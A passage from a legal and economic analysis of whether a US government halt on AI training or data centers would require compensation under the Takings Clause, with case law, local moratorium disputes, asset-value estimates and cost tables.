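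States differ on when the right begins. The Ohio developer K-Nova argues that under state law a project is governed by the rules in force on the day the builder applies for a permit, according to the Scioto Post. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission approved a data center in November 2026 under the city's old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city changed them.

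Data centers have recently produced many of these disputes. As of August 2026, more than 530 local laws banned or restricted data centers, according to a count cited in the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* On November 3, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Giella (2026) reports in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*.

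One of those measures was in Trenton, Ohio, where the developer Prologis is building a data center of nearly a million square feet that would use 250 megawatts. Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers and issued a certificate for the project that December. Opponents then petitioned for a ban on data centers larger than 25 megawatts, and the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to put it to a vote, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. The ban passed with about 80% of the vote.

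Prologis sued the city in federal court on November 12. It argues that the ban is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a project that already has permits and more than $42 million invested. A week later, a group of residents asked to join the case, arguing that the city and the developer "actually share a common goal," as Nissley (2026) reports in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the ban by early December.

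Money a builder spends after a clear warning counts for less. In August the Herald-Star (2026) reported that the Trenton developer had told the Ohio Supreme Court it had spent $38 million. If both of the developer's figures are right, it spent about $4 million of that while the petition or the vote was pending. A court might treat that $4 million like the money Allied-General spent at Barnwell after the regulator told it to continue at its own risk. But most of the Trenton spending came earlier, so this would not weaken Prologis's case much.

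Congress can override state vested rights, so a builder could not use them to block a federal halt. It would have to seek compensation instead, using its permits and spending as evidence of what it had reasonably expected. That evidence would help only against some orders, because a building permit gives a company the right to put up a data center, not to train any particular model in it. A training ban would leave Prologis free to finish the building and run inference there.

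Suppose construction of the hypothetical campus is half finished when Congress permanently bans new data centers. The company has put $2 billion into land, buildings and power equipment, and has paid a $600 million deposit on chips that have not arrived. If the site and equipment would now sell for $800 million, the company has lost 60% of what it put into them, about the same proportion as in *Walcek*, where the claim failed. The deposit is a separate loss under a contract with the chip maker, and under *Omnia* the government would probably owe nothing for it.

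### What the local suits have decided

Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are 'Unconstitutional,' Lawsuits Claim* (2026) reports that most developers have challenged local bans as violations of due process or equal protection. These cases can show only a limited amount about a federal halt, because developers usually care more about getting permission to build than about compensation, and because the bans stem from neighbors' objections to noise, water use and air pollution in places like Trenton, not from concern about dangerous AI.

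The most informative ruling so far is from Tennessee. The developer DC Blox wanted to build next to the Nashville Zoo, and the city responded with a six-month moratorium on data center permits. The company sued in August 2026, arguing that it already had the permits it needed. In October a federal judge dismissed the case but allowed the company to try again. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that the judge found the company inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming. Accounts differ on how much of the suit failed. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, describes it as largely dismissed. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reports that three of nine claims failed and that the judge refused to block the moratorium.

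The moratorium ended on December 1, but the city had adopted new data center rules by then. That week its zoning board decided that DC Blox had no vested right to build under the old rules, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026). The company can appeal. Nashville's mayor has also started trying to acquire the site by eminent domain, the Nashville Banner reports. The city would have to pay for the land if it used eminent domain, but perhaps not if it kept the data center out through zoning.

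The October dismissal shows that a company can lose before a court considers how much a moratorium cost it. That problem could be worse in a federal case about AI, where one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may have only a contract for computing power.

A Texas case raised the takings question more directly. RCM Hill had contracts to buy more than 800 acres in Hill County for over $80 million and planned a 1,235-megawatt data center there. In May 2026 the county banned data center construction. RCM Hill alleged a regulatory taking in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026). It had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land that the county had mostly appraised at $7,100 an acre, so the ban would leave it with contracts to buy farmland at about 14 times its appraised value.

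That is a loss of about 93% of the price, but a court might not have measured the loss that way. The company didn't own the land yet and had spent less than $1 million on the project. The farmers who owned it still had farms worth as much as before anyone proposed a data center. The county dropped the ban within about two months, according to Heatmap News, so the case may never produce a ruling on the taking. Texas counties also generally lack the power to block development, according to The Texas Tribune, so RCM Hill had an easier argument than anyone would have against an act of Congress.

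The complaint shows how a short ban can cause a much longer delay. To keep its place in the state's review of large new electricity users, RCM Hill had to confirm by July that it had every local approval it needed. The company said missing the deadline would delay the project by a year or more. A three-month federal pause could have the same effect on a half-built campus, and its owner would want a court to count the whole delay.

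In New Jersey, Hexa Builders sued Monroe Township for $300 million after the township banned data centers and rejected its application. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the case had moved to federal court. Hexa did not have a permit, so its claim to a vested right looks weaker than Prologis's.

### Arizona's promise to pay

Arizona landowners may be able to get compensation without proving a constitutional taking. Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006, requires state and local governments to pay owners when a new land use law reduces the value of their property. A 10% loss can be enough, although a claim over a loss that small would almost never succeed under *Penn Central*. The government can avoid paying by exempting the owner from the new law. The Arizona Republic's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* reported in November 2026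 that the measure could make it expensive for the state to restrict data centers. No court appears to have applied the measure to a data center ban yet.

Proposition 207 has exceptions for laws that protect public health and safety, and Arizona's cities would probably argue that limits on noise and pollution qualify. The proposition would help an AI company even less against a federal halt, because it does not bind Congress, covers land and buildings but not chips, and excuses Arizona from paying for rules that federal law requires. If Congress made the states enforce part of a halt, an Arizona data center owner would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment.

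## How losses would be valued and how large claims could be

A company that proves a taking still has to prove what it lost. Courts settled most of the rules for valuing losses in cases about land and wartime supplies, and under those rules an AI company would often receive much less than the loss it reports to its shareholders. The total bill could range from less than $1 billion to several trillion dollars, depending mainly on what the government orders.

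### What the government pays for

The usual measure of compensation is fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. This can be far less than an owner needs to replace the property. In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the government took three summer camps that a Lutheran church body ran in Pennsylvania and offered $485,400. The church wanted about $5.8 million because new camps would have to meet rules that did not apply to the old ones. The Supreme Court held that market value was enough. If the government seized an AI company's chips, the company would likewise get what the chips would sell for, and probably nothing for the months it might wait for new ones.

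Market value also leaves out much of what makes a company valuable. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took a family's land in Maryland for a weapons testing ground. The land was unusually good for growing the corn the family canned, and the family could not restart the business elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the land but not for the business. But the government does owe something for lost customers if it takes over a business and runs it, as the Army did with the laundry in *Kimball*.

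Income is still evidence of a cluster's value, because a buyer decides what to pay by estimating what the cluster will earn. That value includes the rent the chips can bring in, but not profit that depends on the company's brand, its staff or its next model.

For a temporary taking, the usual measure is fair rental value. In *Yuba Natural Resources v. United States* (1990), the government kept a company from dredging for gold for more than five years. The company asked for its lost profits, but the Federal Circuit allowed only the rental value of the mining rights. Chips have an active rental market, which should make them easier to value than a gold mine, though rental prices depend on the length of the contract. *General Motors* helps owners because the Supreme Court let a tenant that lost its warehouse for a short time claim the price of a short-term rental rather than a share of its lower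 long-term rent.

Some courts have used a less generous measure when a regulation caused the loss. In *Wheeler v. City of Pleasant Grove* (1990), an Alabama city had blocked an apartment project for 14 months, which cut the value of the land from $2.3 million to $200,000. The Eleventh Circuit awarded the owners $59,841, the return they could have earned over those 14 months on a quarter of the lost $2.1 million. It excluded the rest because they would have borrowed that share.

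Measured by lost rent, a one-year shutdown of the hypothetical $10 billion campus would cost $3 billion. Under the Alabama measure, without the reduction for borrowing, the award would be $680 million, which is an 8% return on $8.5 billion of lost value. But that measure assumes the property regains its value afterward, as land does, while chips lose value permanently as they age. If a court added a year's depreciation on $6 billion of chips with a five-year life, which is $1.2 billion, the award would be about $1.9 billion.

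Interest runs from the day of the taking until the government pays. Because takings suits often last a decade or more and courts now often compound the interest, it can exceed the original award.

### When the price has already fallen

Property may lose much of its market value before the government acts. Suppose the campus's chips are worth $6 billion in January. They fall to $5 billion while Congress debates a seizure and to $2 billion after the law passes in July. Officials take them in September. If the government owed only the September price, it could reduce the compensation for any seizure by announcing it early.

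The Supreme Court ruled out that approach in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), holding that courts must ignore any fall in value that the coming taking caused once the government "was committed" to the project. The campus owner would therefore get about $5 billion. It would bear the first $1 billion of the loss itself, since a drop in price during a political debate is an ordinary risk of ownership. The owner would argue for an early commitment date, such as the day the president and congressional leaders announced a deal, and the government would argue for the day the law passed.

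The rule can also reduce what owners receive. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Court held that the government did not have to pay for a rise in land prices that its own project had caused. The Court applied similar reasoning to movable goods in *United States v. Cors* (1949), where the government's wartime demand had driven up the price of a tugboat it requisitioned. If a halt raised the value of existing model weights and the government later seized them as part of the same program, it could argue that it did not owe the increase.

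The government's best way to pay less would be to act in two steps. Suppose Congress bans training, a court finds that the ban is not a taking, and two years later the government requisitions the idle chips. It would argue that the market price under the lawful ban is just compensation. *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) supports this. In 1944 the government requisitioned a company's black pepper and offered the legal ceiling price of 6.63 cents a pound. The company wanted 22 cents, partly because it could have kept the pepper until price controls ended. The Supreme Court held that the ceiling price was just compensation. A chip owner who argued that its chips would recover their value when the halt ended would be making a weaker version of the company's argument, because stored chips lose value much faster than pepper.

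Owners would reply that the ban and the purchase were one project from the start. In a 2009 case about land near the Everglades, the Eleventh Circuit indicated that courts may disregard an earlier restriction if its main purpose was to push down the price before a condemnation. That would be hard to prove about a halt, which has another obvious purpose. Imposing the ban before the purchase could therefore save the government hundreds of billions of dollars.

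### From capital spending to assets in the ground

A rough estimate of the total needs only a few inputs:

- **Exposure** = value of the assets × share the order covers × fraction of value lost after reuse or resale
- **Expected cost** = exposure × chance that a court finds a taking

For a training ban on the hypothetical campus, the exposure is $6 billion of chips × 40% × 50%, or $1.2 billion. If the chance of a taking is 5%, the expected cost is $60 million.

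The value of all American AI assets is much harder to estimate. Most estimates start from capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the October guidance of the four largest spenders. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. They had spent more than $515 billion of that total by the end of September. The four have spent more than $2 trillion over their lifetimes.

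A court would probably arrive at less than that $2 trillion, because older servers have lost most of their worth. Alphabet says that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its recent technical investment and generally last six years. The other 35% went into data centers, which last seven to 40 years.

The last three years account for most of the remaining value. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that such spending grows about 70% a year, which gives roughly $430 billion for 2025. With $730 billion for 2026, the three years total $1.41 trillion. If the other companies' spending resembles Alphabet's and buildings last 25 years on average, about $1.21 trillion of that value will remain at the end of 2026.

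Much of the spending is not for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Even cloud spending includes ordinary web hosting and databases. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a total for AI alone that was a little over half of the companies' lifetime spending at the time, though the share must be higher for recent years.

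Some of the assets are also abroad, where a US order would not reach them directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. Those estimates cover all kinds of data centers, and American companies probably keep more than half of their AI chips at home. The third correction raises the total, because owners other than the four companies, including Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX and joint ventures such as Meta's Hyperion campus, also have large clusters.

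| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' remaining assets from 2024–2026 | $1.21 trillion | $1.21 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| Share that is for AI | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Share in the United States | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Addition for other owners | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| US AI assets, rounded | $450 billion | $900 billion | $1.4 trillion |

The percentages in the table are judgments, but a second estimate is consistent with the middle figure. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Estimating earlier years' spending from the same 70% growth rate and applying the same depreciation gives about $1.7 trillion of AI assets worldwide. Half to two-thirds of that is $830 billion to $1.1 trillion.

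All of these are accounting values, but a court would want market values. When chips are scarce, used ones can sell for more than their book value. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% during the year. But if a much better chip came out, the market price could fall below book value within months.

### Spending that companies have only promised

Companies seeking compensation would probably start with a much larger number. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, with $1.3 trillion in lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet alone had committed to more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's own figures of $924 billion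 in purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases that have not started and other obligations.

An August analysis by the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix, also arrived at about $3 trillion, but it covered nine companies, including the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Such totals can count the same project twice, once when a cloud company promises to buy chips and again when the chip designer promises to buy the parts for them.

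Bloomberg also warned that the five companies define their commitments differently. Alphabet and Amazon include content licenses, and Meta includes consumer hardware. Sean (2026) notes in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that a purchase commitment stays off a company's balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Until then the company has a contract but no chips, so under *Omnia* it usually has no takings claim if a halt makes the contract pointless.

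A company can also leave some large commitments for far less than their full value. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* collects Anthropic's contracts from its suppliers' filings. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave for roughly $3.75 billion. By contrast, Anthropic's lease of a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky lasts 20 years.

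An estimate of claims should therefore include almost nothing for promised spending, apart from deposits, leases and buildings that the government directly takes or shuts down. The losses would be real, but they would matter more in Congress than in court because many would fall on suppliers with no claim, including some in Taiwan and South Korea.

### How much computing goes to training

The share of assets that a training ban would cover depends on who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest ran other companies' models, recommended videos and advertisements, or did other work that the ban would not affect.

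The frontier developers also use much of their computing to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for inference, a larger share than the year before, and about half for research and development, which includes training. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, based on press reports that Epoch AI compiled.

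Half of a little less than half is somewhat under 25%. A ban with a computing threshold would cover less than that, since many experiments are small. If it stopped only the final run that produces a new model, it might cover very little, because Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of research computing costs at all three companies it examined. But frontier developers do most of their work in the United States, so their share of American chips is probably larger than their share of the world's. A range of 5% to 35%, with 20% in the middle, seems reasonable.

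### Surplus chips and the price of inference

The last input is the fraction of value that chips lose when they switch from training to inference, and it depends on what happens to the price of inference. Suppose 20% of American AI chips have been training and they all switch in the same month. The chips available for other work go from 80% of the total to 100%, an increase of a quarter. The price then depends on how strongly customers respond:

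| If a 10% lower price raises demand by about | Price of inference falls by |
|---|---|
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 11% |

These figures assume that chips can move easily between the two jobs and that nothing else changes. Both assumptions are doubtful, but chips have been in short supply. In October, Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

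A 25% jump is also small by the industry's standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a 25% increase takes less than three months, so a ban would bring forward only that much growth. Chip buyers could absorb the surplus by postponing orders, which would move part of the loss to chip makers.

The effect could last longer if demand for inference depends on new models. Customers might stop expanding their use of AI once they knew the models would not improve. Or they might build more on the existing models because nothing better was coming. There is no good evidence on which response would be larger.

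A surplus spreads the loss well beyond the chips that were training. In the middle case, American AI chips are worth $540 billion, or 60% of the $900 billion total, the same share as on the hypothetical campus. If the price of inference fell permanently by 20% and chip values fell by the same percentage, chip owners would lose $108 billion. Only $22 billion of that would fall on the chips that had been training. The government would dispute the other $86 billion, which would fall on chips whose use never changed.

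### What the leading developers would cost

If the government bought the leading developers outright, the value of chips and buildings would hardly matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use. The government would mainly be paying for their models, methods, contracts and expected profits.

Anthropic now has a market price. In May 2026 it was worth about $965 billion, according to press reports cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Before its share offering that November, it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a figure Porcaro uses in discussing a seizure. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that its value reached $2.01 trillion when trading opened on November 19 and ended that day at about $1.75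 trillion. Duprey's *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (2026) reports that the company had lost nearly $500 billion in value four trading days after the debut.

No halt caused those swings. If a court had to value the company on the day of a taking, moving that day by less than a week could have changed the award by hundreds of billions of dollars. Alphabet, a larger and older company, is only a little more stable. It lost $500 billion in market value in one day in October.

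Even Anthropic's value on a single day is open to dispute. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan 2026) gives a figure $450 billion lower than ABC News does for the same closing price. The two totals imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. The difference probably comes from options, convertible notes and other rights to shares that do not exist yet. A government buying the whole company would have to decide what those rights were worth. Shareholders would probably also ask for a premium over the market price, as Porcaro notes, because buyers usually pay extra for control.

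Very little of Anthropic's price reflects what it earns now, because investors are paying for growth that they expect mostly from models that do not exist yet. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Most of that was an accounting charge, and its operating loss was only $1.26 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $35 billion in the 12 months to September, so a price of $1.4 trillion is about 40 times that revenue.

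A training ban could therefore wipe out much of the company's market value without taking anything that legally counts as property. Shareholders might lose $700 billion while the company's compensable loss was a few billion, or nothing. A halt would also save developers money. Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion for 2025, with $4.1 billion of its costs going to training. If no competitor could train either, Anthropic could stop spending that money without falling behind. The government would use those savings to argue that the developer's loss was smaller than it looked.

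The weights of one model would be worth far less than the whole company. Nobody has sold a frontier model's weights on an open market, so a court would have to estimate their value. It could start from the cost of training or from future income. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on all its training in 2025. If one model's weights brought in $35 billion a year at the 40% gross margin Anthropic projected for 2025, and a better model replaced them after a year, they would be worth about $14 billion. Under a halt, no better model would replace them, so the owner would want to count several more years of income. A court would probably reject that under the rule that price increases caused by the government's own project don't count.

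### Three orders compared

The next table applies the formula to a training ban, a permanent shutdown and a compulsory purchase of two developers. The assets are only chips for the training ban but include buildings and power equipment for the shutdown. The shutdown's middle case uses the 85% loss from the hypothetical campus. The low case assumes the order covers only half of the assets and owners can sell some chips abroad.

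The purchase covers Anthropic and OpenAI but not the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX, which have no separate market price. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its value is assumed to equal Anthropic's. The middle case uses the $1.4 trillion target for each company. The low case halves that figure, assuming that fear of a halt had cut prices before the government was committed. The high case uses Anthropic's first-day close of $1.75 trillion and adds a 20% premium for control.

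| Order and case | Assets | Share covered | Value lost | Exposure | Chance of a taking | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban, low | $270 billion | 5% | 5% | $0.7 billion | 1% | $7 million |
| Training ban, middle | $540 billion | 20% | 20% | $22 billion | 5% | $1.1 billion |
| Training ban, high | $840 billion | 35% | 50% | $147 billion | 10% | $15 billion |
| Shutdown, low | $450 billion | 50% | 60% | $135 billion | 20% | $27 billion |
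| Shutdown, middle | $900 billion | 80% | 85% | $612 billion | 40% | $245 billion |
| Shutdown, high | $1.4 trillion | 100% | 95% | $1.3 trillion | 60% | $800 billion |
| Purchase, low | $1.4 trillion | 100% | 100% | $1.4 trillion | 100% | $1.4 trillion |
| Purchase, middle | $2.8 trillion | 100% | 100% | $2.8 trillion | 100% | $2.8 trillion |
| Purchase, high | $4.2 trillion | 100% | 100% | $4.2 trillion | 100% | $4.2 trillion |

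The chances of a taking are the least well-supported numbers in the table. They are the earlier legal conclusions expressed as percentages, and no data could confirm them.

The type of order the government issues matters more than any other input. In the middle cases, a shutdown creates 28 times as much exposure as a training ban, and its expected cost is more than 200 times as high because owners are also more likely to win. If the government could enforce a training ban with inspectors or slower network cables instead of switching data centers off, it would avoid most of the potential cost.

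For the training ban, the estimated exposure depends most on the fraction of value lost after reuse. Raising that fraction from 5% to 50%, with everything else at its middle value, raises the exposure from $5 billion to $54 billion. Varying the share of chips used for training changes the exposure from $5 billion to $38 billion, and varying the value of the chips changes it from $11 billion to $34 billion. Studying what would happen to the inference market would therefore be more useful than finding the exact number of chips.

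The exposure from a shutdown depends most on the value of the assets. Varying that value moves the exposure between $306 billion and $952 billion, while varying the share covered moves it between $383 billion and $765 billion. The chance of a taking affects the expected cost nearly as much as the value of the assets does.

The expected cost of a shutdown is an average of very different outcomes, so the government would probably pay much more or much less. Thousands of owners might sue, but they would raise the same legal questions in the same courts, so one appeal could decide most of the claims. In the middle case, the government would probably owe either a small part of $612 billion or most of it, though a ruling that favored chip lessors over campus owners would lead to an amount in between. With 4% annual interest, compounded over eight years of litigation, $612 billion would grow to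 about $838 billion.

A short temporary shutdown would cost the government less than a permanent one. If rent were 30% of the assets' value a year, as for the campus, idling 80% of $900 billion in assets would create an exposure of about $216 billion a year. The owners would also be less likely to win over a short halt. After three years, the total rent would exceed the middle exposure for a permanent shutdown. By then the government might prefer to argue that it had taken the chips outright in the first year, since it would not have to pay rent on chips it had already bought.

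Delay would raise every figure for physical assets. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027 unless something slows the industry. On the same depreciation assumptions, the remaining value of their assets would grow by about 63% in a year, and the middle estimate of exposure for a permanent shutdown would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

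### What the government has paid before

Past payments for takings are far smaller than these amounts. One of the largest went to the Penn Central railroad, which had lost its case over the tower above Grand Central. In 1976 Congress transferred most of the bankrupt company's rail lines and equipment to Conrail, a new corporation. After years of dispute over what the failing railroad was worth, the government settled in 1980 for about $2.1 billion, or roughly $8 billion in today's money. The middle estimate of exposure for a shutdown is about 75 times that.

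Payments for regulatory takings have been smaller still. A 1977 law on strip mining kept the company Whitney Benefits from mining its coal in Wyoming, and a court found that this was a taking. The original award was about $60 million. With interest, the case settled for about $200 million in 1995, an unusually large sum for a claim over a regulation. Even the middle estimate of exposure from a training ban, $22 billion, is more than 100 times that settlement, before adjusting for inflation.

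The federal government has paid larger sums for broken contracts. It promised nuclear power companies that it would start collecting their spent fuel in 1998, never did, and has since paid them more than $10 billion in damages. Those payments were spread over more than two decades, and the companies could rely on signed contracts. A successful shutdown claim could require 60 times as much, or close to a tenth of a year's federal spending, perhaps in a single judgment.

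Totals this large could affect whether a court finds the government liable. A judge is supposed to decide whether a taking occurred before considering the cost, but with $612 billion at stake, Holmes's worry in *Mahon* about paying for every loss would be hard to ignore. But the same figure would help owners argue that the public should share the burden.

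## Reasons to pay, or not, when the Constitution does not require it

In the middle estimate, a training ban would cut about $22 billion from the value of the chips used for training, and their owners would probably win nothing in court. Congress could pay them anyway, because the Takings Clause sets only the minimum the government must pay. Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, argued that legislatures and agencies should decide more compensation questions themselves, because judges need general rules and he thought those rules often gave strange results. For example, a government that widens a road will probably have to pay for a foot or two of frontage that the owner never used, but it may owe nothing to a business that loses its passing traffic.

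### Who should carry the burden

Supporters of payment would start with the principle that a few people should not have to bear public burdens alone. Justice Hugo Black stated it in his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Armstrong*, the 1960 case about shipbuilding liens, and *Lingle* repeated it. Supporters would argue that if stopping training at a few companies makes everyone safer, the public should share the cost. Congress can act on that principle even if no court would call a halt a taking.

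It is hard to decide which burdens belong to the public, and *Uncompensated Takings* (Lee 2019) points out that Black never explained which do. Readers usually assume he was concerned with equal treatment. Lee thinks Black more likely meant that the public should pay for losses it imposes for its own benefit, because he stressed in the same passage that the government had acted "for its own advantage."

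Lee then separates losses that produce a public benefit from losses that are side effects. A draft enlarges the army only because conscripts serve, so their burden creates the benefit. A new expressway takes customers from shops on the old road, but the shops' losses do not make anyone's journey faster. A training ban makes the public safer because chips stop training, and the resulting fall in the price of inference adds nothing to that safety. By this reasoning, Congress would have a reason to pay for the $22 billion loss, but much less reason to pay for the $86 billion that cheaper inference would cost the owners of other chips.

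Lee developed this argument for property that the government acquires, and left regulation for later work. He also thinks that members of a community owe each other a duty not to cause certain kinds of harm. An opponent of payment could say that frontier developers were breaching that duty, and should no more be paid to stop than a factory that was poisoning a river. So *Armstrong* supports paying the companies only if Congress sees frontier training as a legitimate business that must stop for the public's benefit.

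The principle applies whether or not investors could foresee the halt, since the burden on them is the same either way. A company's influence over the law matters more, because it is harder to say that the public forced a burden on a company that helped write the law.

### Michelman's comparison of costs

Michelman offered a test that does not require agreement about fairness. It compares three amounts:

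- **Efficiency gains:** what the people who benefit from a measure would pay to have it, minus what the losers would demand to accept it.
- **Demoralization costs:** the distress that losers and their sympathizers feel because nobody offers compensation, plus the future production that society loses because they, and others who fear the same treatment, work or invest less.
- **Settlement costs:** the time, effort and resources needed to settle the claims, including similar claims that officials could not easily tell apart.

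The government should pay when demoralization costs exceed settlement costs. It should drop the measure if the smaller of the two exceeds the efficiency gains.

Settlement costs exclude the compensation itself, which only moves money from taxpayers to owners. Suppose the government shut down AI data centers and owners lost $612 billion, the middle estimate. If lawyers, appraisers and hearings cost 2% of that, settlement costs would be about $12 billion. The government should then pay the full $612 billion if leaving the owners unpaid would do more than $12 billion of harm to future investment and morale.

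That bar seems too low, partly because Michelman's definition leaves out the harm higher taxes do to the economy. If each dollar of tax cost the economy 20 cents in lost activity, raising $612 billion would cost another $122 billion, and demoralization would have to exceed about $135 billion to justify paying.

Nobody can measure demoralization directly. Michelman thought that asking the owners wouldn't work either, because they would not know the answer and would have reason to exaggerate. He looked instead for circumstances that would alarm an ordinary observer. He reasoned that people can live with the risk of accidents but remain anxious if a majority might deliberately exploit them. Owners therefore have a stronger claim if their loss is large, unusual and easy to measure, or if the restriction's benefits are doubtful. They have a weaker claim if they share in the benefits or had enough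 influence to win concessions while the government was drafting the restriction.

Some of these considerations favor paying AI companies. Their losses would be large and unusual, chips have market prices, and many people would doubt that a halt was worth its cost. Political influence is a reason not to pay the largest developers, whose executives testify before Congress and publish their own outlines for legislation. This reason is much weaker for a company that owns one building and leases it to them.

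The harm to future investment depends on what other investors conclude from the halt. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, accepts that a government that seizes capital at will may scare investors away for years, but he distinguishes this from a policy of seizing dangerous assets, which discourages people from acquiring them. A drug company has little reason to fear a halt that rests on clear evidence about frontier training. It might worry more about a shutdown that also idled harmless inference because officials had not prepared a way to monitor it.

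### Payment as a way to reduce resistance

A halt might pass sooner and face fewer lawsuits if the government compensated those who lost money from it. Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid a lot for their licenses and fight any attempt to open the market, but might stop if the government compensated them. AI companies could likewise fight a halt in Congress and then in court.

By the earlier estimates, a payment that brought a permanent shutdown forward from the end of 2027 to the end of 2026 would keep about $390 billion of investment from being stranded and reduce the danger sooner.

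Kaplow has two doubts about buying off opposition to a law. Payment can help pass a bad law as much as a good one, particularly if Congress pays only the losers with political influence. And if companies learn that they can be paid to drop their opposition, they will lobby harder for privileges in the first place. The argument for buying off opposition works only if investors can influence the law, so it favors the largest developers, which have the weakest claim under Michelman's test.

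### Lenders and pension funds

Supporters of payment would also point to people who never chose to invest in frontier AI, such as retirees whose pension funds hold shares in the developers or bonds backed by data centers. If many borrowers defaulted at once, the losses could spread to banks and businesses with no connection to AI.

Compensating chip owners would be a clumsy way to protect these people. A pension fund with 5% of its assets in AI companies would lose 2.5% of its value if those shares fell by half. Most of that fall would reflect lower expectations for future models, so a refund for chips would restore little of it. Lenders would benefit more because the chips secure their loans, but they also charged interest for taking the risk of default. If Congress feared a banking crisis, it could support the banks directly at much lower cost.

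A promise to protect only pension funds could also backfire. Kaplow warns that if the government is more likely to rescue ordinary people than large corporations, ordinary people will tend to end up holding the risky assets. Pension funds would have a reason to buy the data center debt that other investors were trying to sell.

### Treating a ban as a business risk

The main economic argument against payment is that it encourages companies to build things the government will probably stop them from using. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) found that if an owner's choices do not affect the government's decision to take land, paying nothing is efficient and paying in full is not. An owner who expects full payment ignores the chance that a new building will go to waste.

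Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument to nearly every change in law. He argued that the risk of a new law is much like the risk of a new competitor or a flood. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. If it pays manufacturers when it bans a dangerous product, they make too much of the product before the ban. He concluded that investors should bear legal risk and manage it like other risks, by insuring against it or spreading their money across many investments.

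Kaplow also argues that the government should treat gains and losses alike. A training ban might raise the value of a developer's existing model. If Congress then paid the developer for its chips without subtracting that gain, the developer could end up richer than before the ban.

Other scholars doubt that investors could find insurance against changes in the law. Masur and Nash concluded that private markets cannot supply enough of it, and Shavell's *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014) found that it is generally unavailable. The lack of insurance is a serious problem for someone whose savings are in one building, but it matters much less for Microsoft or Alphabet, whose shareholders can spread their risk by owning other companies.

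### A $10 billion cluster and a 40% chance of a ban

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build a $10 billion cluster. The cluster will return $13 billion if no ban comes and nothing if one does, and the firm thinks there is a 40% chance of a ban.

- **Without compensation**, the expected return is 60% × $13 billion, or $7.8 billion. That is less than the cost, so the firm does not build.
- **With its cost refunded after a ban**, the firm also expects 40% × $10 billion, or $4 billion, from the government. The expected return rises to $11.8 billion, so the firm builds.

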